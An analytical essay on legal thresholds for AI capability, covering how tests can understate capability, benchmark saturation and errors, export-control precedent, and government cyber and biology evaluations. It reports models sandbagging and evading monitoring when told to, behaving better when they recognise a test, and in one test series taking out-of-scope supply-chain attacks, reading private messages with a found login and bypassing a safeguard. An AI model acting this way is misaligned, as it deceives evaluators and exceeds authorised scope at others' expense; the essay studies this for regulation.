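Companies that advertise their benchmark results want high scores, so benchmark operators concentrate on preventing inflated ones. They keep questions secret so that models can't memorise the answers, and they discard results when a model cheats. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could exploit rules against inflation by asking the regulator to discard any task its model might have seen in training, which would lower the score. For a dangerous capability, some of those tasks should arguably count, since an attacker can use a method whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

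A developer may also want its model to score high on repairing software and low on breaking into it, although the skills overlap. Suppose that earlier models' repair scores predicted their hacking scores, with errors that had a standard deviation of 10 points. If a new model's repair score predicts a hacking score of 70% but the model scores 40%, the regulator has good reason to test further. The gap wouldn't prove manipulation, because the developer may have removed hacking material from the training data as a safety measure.

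### Routes to a low score

A score can understate a model's capability without any dishonesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80% as the warning line. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra might have got some of those 16 additional questions wrong, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two scores. OpenAI reported both and kept its stricter biological safeguards. A less careful company could accurately report only the first score, which is below the warning line.

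The possible routes fall into five groups, most of which have less effect on an operation count:

| Route | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a compute count |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of version | An early or heavily restricted version scores lower | Small, because the count covers the training run |
| Low effort in elicitation | The test misses abilities that better tools would bring out | None |
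| Training that affects test performance | The model does worse on the test than in use | Extra training adds operations |
| Selective reporting | The regulator sees only the lowest results | The developer can leave out operations, but cloud records may reveal them |
| Division of a product | Each part stays below the line, though the parts together exceed it | The developer can divide training between several models |

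Compute thresholds also have loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*) estimate that building a new model from an existing one can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A developer could then match a 10^26 FLOP model while using only about 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again saves 20% to 76% of training compute. A developer can also usually make up for about 100 times less training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run the finished model.

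These savings matter because they leave a capable model below the threshold. But the developer has to design the model differently, and a model that needs 100 times more computing per answer is expensive to sell. Testing less thoroughly is the cheapest way to lower a capability score, because it saves the developer money. Lawmakers can close some of the compute loopholes by changing which computing counts toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and the three state laws already count it. If a developer splits a product across several models or tools, a capability statute could require testers to combine every model and tool the developer offers.

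### When the model recognises a test

A model can also distort its own test results. Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that people could instruct models to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, or that models could choose to do so, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might do this to improve its chances of deployment, for example. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, whether a developer arranges it or the model chooses it.

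A model that underperforms only on tests has to be able to tell them from ordinary use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this model, released in September 2025, showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. A year later, Apollo Research found that, at one effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% at its highest setting.

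Written comments may undercount models' awareness of being tested, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. It judged that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These measures differ too much to form a single trend, but the newer model showed more awareness in each study. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

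Awareness also depends on how realistic the test is. In a simulation based on real coding work at OpenAI, Astra mentioned a test in only 9.6% of its attempts, still well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%.

cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes behaviour, which is what a regulator most needs to know. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark. The previous version barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative after only a couple of days' work.

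Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings. The models did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered, since they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly and 22.8% when they guessed the opposite.

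OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. That is good enough for comparing models, but a legal threshold depends on the score itself, which was off by as much as 37 points.

These studies measured conduct, such as following rules, and none shows a model hiding a dangerous ability without being told to. OpenAI separately tested whether Astra could hide one when instructed. Astra's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell by about 16 points when it was told to underperform, a drop large enough to move many models across a threshold. When testers also told it to avoid detection, monitoring often missed the underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

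### Detecting sandbagging and undoing it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, of how well testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training the models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

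Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model to its full ability. But training also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Not knowing why a model first scored low does little harm to a legal trigger, because the regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do. If a little training raises the score, someone who stole the weights could get the same improvement, even if the first score was not manipulated. The reason would matter more for a fine for manipulation, because the regulator would have to prove wrongdoing, and three of the testers' first four accusations were false.

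Examples from other tests did not restore performance. The model clause above prohibits fine-tuning on the scored tasks, so an agency would have to set aside some tasks of the same kind for training.

Taylor and colleagues caution that their exercise more closely resembles a dishonest developer hiding a model's abilities than a model underperforming on its own, which may be harder to reverse. They also used tests with clearly correct answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended work such as a long attack on a network.

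### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while exceeding the limits on the road. The American and European laboratory tests each followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Software in the cars detected the test conditions and applied the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by publishing emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame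 the equipment for the high readings.

California's regulator then investigated. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall that failed to fix the problem. The road test had revealed the discrepancy, but Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

AI regulators have no test as good as the road test for cars. A car pollutes whenever someone drives it, but attacks with AI are rare, and a regulator shouldn't wait for one to succeed. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use comes closest, but it suits common situations. For a rare and dangerous skill, testers can disguise some tasks as ordinary work and see whether the score changes.

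Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, so investigators could look for documents and witnesses. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and then there would be no such evidence to find.

### Remedies and existing law

Secret test items stop a developer from training a model on the exact questions. They do less to stop the model from recognizing that it is being tested, because the style of a test or a flaw in a simulation may reveal this. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to know what the law requires.

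Access to a version of the model without safeguards solves the problem of refusals, provided the developer supplies the right version. A tester can check this by comparing it with the safeguarded version on harmless tasks, where the two should perform about equally well.

With independent elicitation, developers no longer set the level of effort, but Brundage and colleagues point out that they can still affect the timing, scope and publication of outside testing. The paper calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, and for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

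OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors are an example of a voluntary arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

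A statute could require a company to log every run of the designated test, including abandoned ones, along with the version and settings, so that an auditor can find results the company left out. But Brundage and colleagues think that only the highest of their four audit levels could rule out significant deception by the company, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Audits can still make deception riskier. If a company saves *G* by hiding a result and has a probability *q* of being caught and fined *F*, hiding it is profitable on average when *G* > *qF*. With a saving of $50 million and a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to deter a company that cared only about money. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3%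 of its worldwide annual turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

Whistleblower protection raises *q* because employees may be the only people who know that the company submitted a weaker version of its model or told its testers to stop early.

Existing laws contain several of these remedies, though legislators did not write them for a capability trigger:

| Remedy | European Union | California |
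|---|---|---|
| Unseen test items | No requirement | No requirement |
| Versions without safeguards | The voluntary Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards | No requirement |
| Independent testing | The Commission may evaluate models itself or appoint experts; the Code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
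| Records | Developers must keep technical documentation, including test results | Developers must keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years |
| False statements | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act | Protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |

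On independent checks, the yearly audits in Illinois go further than California's disclosure rule.

The rules on false statements would cover a company that invented a result, but might not cover one that accurately reported a weak test. California also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A capability statute would therefore need a separate duty to test thoroughly, with a penalty for testing inadequately even when every reported number is true.

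## What happens to a threshold when tests become too easy

A capability threshold can stop working even if nobody manipulates the test, because models keep improving. People tend to use "saturated" for any outgrown test, which groups together several problems that need different remedies. Strictly, a test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer be used to tell them apart. A test may also contain errors, or its answers may have leaked into the models' training data. Or the test may still measure capability well, but nearly every new model passes the threshold.

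### When top scores do no harm

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 60% on a hacking test, and the three newest models score 97%, 98% and 99%. The test can't show which of them is best, but that doesn't affect how the law applies, because the duty covers all three.

A threshold between 55% and 65% depends on tasks that distinguish models at those two scores. These tasks still do so after stronger models have mastered them, so saturation is harmless when the threshold is well below the maximum score.

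A test that has become too easy is a problem when the legal threshold is close to the maximum score, or when the law sets several levels. A law could still use ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, to identify models that can write working attacks, but not to set a higher level for models that can do more. METR's tests of the length of tasks a model can complete have a similar limit, since METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. A regulator who retests a model after further training also learns nothing about its progress if it already had full marks.

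### Errors and leaked answers

The best-documented cases come from mathematics and software rather than dangerous capabilities. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best score was about 5%, though *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 unpublished problems then in the set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

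The test changed between the last two scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. These 19 problems are too few to explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but the errors would have mattered to a law that relied on the test. If all 19 had wrong answers on file, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62%, and a legal threshold of 70% would have exempted it.

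SWE-bench Verified had a similar hidden ceiling. Its 500 software repairs came from public projects, and three experts checked each one before the benchmark's release in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct repairs, for instance because a repair did not use a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

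About 82 of the test's problems, or 16.4%, were faulty. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. If a law had set its threshold at 85%, whether it applied to a model could have depended on what that model had seen in training.

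OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249.

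If both figures are right, models passed at least a tenth of the tasks despite faults in them, because 80.3% and 30% add up to more than 100%. One reason is that some checks were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs, so errors can raise a score as well as lower it. Under a legal threshold, a developer just above the line would look for checks that are too lenient, and a regulator would look for ones that are too strict. A statute should require an independent body to audit every task before anyone knows which companies the result will help, and to recalculate past scores when it removes a task.

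### When the threshold covers too many models

A threshold can stay accurate and still cover far more models than the legislature expected, as Kumar and Manning's forecasts showed for compute. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that figure. She sees the growing coverage as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

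That objection is weaker if the capability threshold marks real danger. If a model above the threshold can help someone attack a hospital's network, the fiftieth such model is as capable as the first. It may add little harm if attackers can already use the other 49, but that depends on those models' safeguards, since fifty well-guarded models give an attacker much less help than one unguarded model. A large number of models above the threshold is therefore a reason to give the regulator more staff or simplify the paperwork, and only sometimes a reason to move the threshold.

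### The supercomputer precedent

US export controls on computers show how a legal metric can fail even when officials keep updating it. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to send powerful computers to certain countries, and the rules measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon reached limits meant for supercomputers, so the government had to keep raising the limits to protect American manufacturers.

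In August 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised one limit for a group of countries that included China, India and Russia from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. In January 2001, the government raised the licensing limit for the same group from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, according to *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*. The last increase, in 2002, raised it to 190,000 MTOPS, according to *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

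Raising the limit did not fix the metric's main fault, its poor ranking of computers. MTOPS rated a cluster of cheap, mass-produced processors as equal to a purpose-built vector supercomputer, which processes long rows of numbers at once and was more valuable for military work. It also counted low-precision operations that ordinary multimedia chips could perform. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this overstated some computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, but the government did not replace the metric until April 2006. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says the controls were, at best, ineffective for several years.

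The new metric, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision operations and gives more weight to vector processors:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *N*

Here *V* and *N* are the trillions of operations per second that a computer's vector and non-vector processors can perform. The new limit was 0.75. A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of non-vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

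A regulator whose capability threshold seems out of date should check whether the test still ranks models by how dangerous they are. If so, raising or lowering the threshold may be enough. If not, the regulator needs a new test. Even a better metric will need its threshold updated. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed in December 2009 to raise its new limit for high-performance computers. The US president's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The group raised the limit again after its 2015 meeting.

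Congress had tried to control these changes by requiring the president to assess the military uses of newly freed computers. GAO found that the 2006 report only partly did this. It did not mention that 28 of the 29 computers exported under strict licence conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for a complete assessment to be practical. An AI statute that required a full study of harm before every adjustment could meet the same objection. It would be more realistic to require the agency to publish which models each change would free.

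The Bureau of Industry and Security also acknowledged that, as officials raised the main limits, they repeatedly overlooked a separate figure of 500 MTOPS in the rules on processing licences. A statute can avoid this by stating its threshold once and referring to it everywhere else.

### How fast an agency can change a rule

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to change a regulation must normally publish the proposal, take public comments and respond to them. It then publishes the final rule and waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that this process, known as notice and comment, takes several months to several years before the final rule is published. For economically significant rules, a White House review typically adds several months.

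Estimates based on METR's tests suggest that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every four months. If the whole process took 18 months, that length would double 4.5 times, growing by a factor of about 23.

| Time to change the rule | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| 24 months | 6 | 64-fold |

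An agency that proposed a threshold suited to one-hour tasks could find, by the time the rule took effect, that the best models were completing tasks of about 23 hours. The trend may not last, and a model that handles tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous. Tests can go out of date as quickly as thresholds. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months, so an agency that started writing a rule around the test in February 2026 would probably still have been writing it when OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

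An agency can skip notice and comment, or just the waiting period, for "good cause", meaning that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day waiting period in October 2023 for a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The exception suits a sudden discovery, such as leaked test answers, better than ordinary saturation, because an agency that has watched scores climb for a year will struggle to explain why it didn't start rulemaking earlier.

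Congress can set a deadline for the final rule or shorten the comment period by statute, but outside experts may use that period to find broken tasks. As a compromise, the agency could put the scoring method and the process for replacing tests through full notice and comment once, then use that process to change individual tasks quickly. Congress would have to authorise this clearly, especially now that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold but not replace compute with another metric. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds and supplement its benchmarks without new legislation.

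### Fixed lines, moving lines and new tests

A legislature can choose among several remedies, and none of them solves every problem:

| Remedy | Top scores near the maximum | Errors or leaked answers | Too many models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute line | Still works if the line is well below the ceiling | No help | No help |
| Line relative to the best models | Fails, because the test can't rank them | No help | Keeps the number steady |
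| Linked replacement test | Restores room at the top | Removes bad tasks, if the shared ones are sound | No help, because the line stays the same |
| Expiry date | Forces a review | Forces a review | Forces a review |

Maldonado favours a moving definition and wants Congress to have CAISI develop one based on dangerous capabilities. If a definition covered only models close to the current best, a model could stop being regulated because a competitor had released something better, even though it was still as dangerous as before.

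The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also compared models with one another, but its reference point was a 2024 model, so the threshold stayed fixed and didn't depend on any one benchmark. A regulator could do the same by naming a specific model and running it on each new test, as long as the model remained available. An open model would be the safest choice, because its developer could not withdraw copies that the regulator already held.

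School examiners have another way to carry a standard from one test to the next. They include some old questions in the new exam and compare results on the old and new questions to work out how much harder the new ones are. A simple version uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model solves 80% of the shared tasks (odds of 4) and 40% of the new ones (odds of two-thirds). Its odds are six times lower on the new tasks. If the old threshold was 60% (odds of 1.5), the equivalent threshold on the new tasks is 20% (odds of 0.25).

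This calculation assumes that the tasks within each set, old and new, are about equally hard and that the same factor holds for every model. Examiners can check such assumptions using results from thousands of pupils, while an AI regulator may have only a dozen models to test. Leaked answers would also distort the link. If the model solved 90% of the shared tasks because it had seen some of them in training, the new threshold would be 10%, and the law would cover weaker models than the legislature intended.

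The regulator also has to link the old test to its replacement before the old one saturates, because shared tasks that every model solves can't show how much harder the new tasks are. For example, Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3% of Epoch AI's successor to it, FrontierMath Erdős. The other models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of the new problems. The two tests also share no problems and require different kinds of answer, so a regulator has no sound way to convert a threshold on one into a threshold on the other.

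The export rules of 2006 used a crude version of linking for some of their minor limits. Officials found a chip that sat at the old limit, calculated its performance under the new formula and rounded up. For example, they used a chip similar to the Intel 386 to convert a limit of 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 on the new scale. One chip is a weak basis for a conversion, but this method let the government replace the formula without reopening the debate over every limit.

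An expiry date guards against an agency failing to review a test. A statute could end the use of a named test after two years unless the agency renewed it, and require an earlier review if the best score passed 90% or an audit found that more than 5% of the tasks were broken. But if the test expired before its replacement was ready, the legal duty could lapse too. The final version of SB 1047 would have avoided such a gap by keeping its original compute threshold in force until the agency adopted a new one. Keeping the old test in force may work poorly if its answers have leaked, so a statute could instead keep the duty in place for models already covered and use a compute threshold for new ones until a replacement test was ready.

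## Test suites run by government institutes

Replacing outdated tests requires an agency that can write new ones, run them on other people's models and defend the results. The public bodies that come closest are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Of the three, only the AI Office can legally compel a company to hand over a model for testing.

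### Powers and access

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute lets it demand access to a model, so it depends on what it calls "voluntary collaborations" with developers. These have given it early access to several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra.

CAISI also relies on agreements. The Biden administration set it up within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that it still had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had passed none of the bills that would grant it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with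 safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is complying when the developer's documents don't settle the question. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it. But because the Act generally excludes internal research models, the Office may be unable to evaluate the unreleased models that the other two bodies test by invitation.

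| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government department; no power to compel | Part of NIST; no statute of its own | AI Act, Article 92 |
| Unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Mostly outside the Act |
| Main subjects | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, model behaviour, persuasion | Hacking, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign models | Systemic risks, including weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control |
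| Publication | Selected results, methods and open-source tools | Selected assessments | No duty to publish evaluation results |

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network for practising attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

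Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The model would score 30% under a law that counted full takeovers and 69% under one that counted steps.

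AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement on this range could be due to chance. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same product name, so a legal finding about "Mythos Preview" would have been out of date within weeks unless it specified the version.

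By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on this range. If a law requires safeguards on the first closed model to pass a threshold, those safeguards may give defenders only about half a year before an open model catches up.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it has access. That might justify a duty to test further, but it is little evidence of whether the model could attack a hospital with a competent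 security team.

The test is cheap to run. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, far less than the $3,000 to $5,000 that van Adrichem and colleagues estimated. At $85 each, the 385 runs needed for a five-point margin would cost about $33,000 in model use, so for some models cost does not justify stopping at ten runs.

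### A harder range, solved at once

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, starting without any login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

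Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate. If a law set its threshold at a 50% success rate, both Astra models would be clearly above it, even with so few runs. The range separates both models sharply from the previous generation but can't rank them against each other.

OpenAI would still have had grounds to contest such a finding. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The range had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

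Other features of the test could have made the result too low, since the model might have performed better with a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

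### How quickly cyber scores are rising

AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the November rate and about 5.9-fold at the February rate, so a law that automatically adjusted its threshold at the November rate would have been off by a factor of two after a year.

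Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the tasks are too easy to show by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI keeps that limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the length. The capped figure is useful for tracking progress, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do, so a developer shouldn't be able to use it as proof that its model is harmless.

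The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### Biology and self-replication

The findings on biology are harder to turn into a threshold. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. The second claim is more relevant to harm, but the headline finding has no figure, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found only weak evidence that models from mid-2025 gave such help.

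In October 2026, AISI published a study of a safeguard for open models that work with proteins, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the training data. AISI found that this works but may not last if someone later fine-tunes the model. A regulator that tested only the original version might therefore record a low score for a model that users could make more dangerous.

In spring 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. It divides self-replication into smaller abilities, such as obtaining computing power and copying the model's weights. By December 2025, AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model it tested had behaved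 harmfully of its own accord. A statute would have to specify how many of these smaller abilities a model needs before it counts as dangerous, since a model that can rent a server but can't copy its weights can't replicate itself.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AISI's tests on Astra in September 2026 measured whether the model attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

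Capability is what a model can do when someone directs it to try. Propensity is what it tends to do without such a request. Zero Energy measures capability because AISI told the models to break in. The simulation measures propensity, though not in a pure form, because a model has to be able to complete an attack before AISI can count it:

rate of completed attacks = chance of trying × chance of success when it tries

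If Sol and Astra both attempted attacks in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, almost exactly the reported figures. Skill doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. But a law that relied on completed attacks alone could treat a more skilful model as a worse-behaved one.

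Propensity also depends heavily on the situation. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra often asked for permission to attack, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify the limits, Astra occasionally completed attacks. It may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

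OpenAI reports a test that ranked the two models the other way round, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, monitoring flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. These included reading private messages with a login the model had found and bypassing a safeguard on a company's software. Both results can be correct, because a model may be more careful in office work than in a hacking exercise. If a statute named only "propensity to attack", each side could cite a government or company test in its favour.

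For misuse, the statute should base its trigger on capability, because a criminal who wants an attack will ask for one, even if the model would not attack unprompted. A model's propensity to attack matters more for accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody wanted the agents to attack. Even for accidents, propensity is better suited to choosing safeguards than to deciding whether the law covers a model, because further training can change a model's behaviour quickly and anyone who obtains the weights can undo good behaviour.

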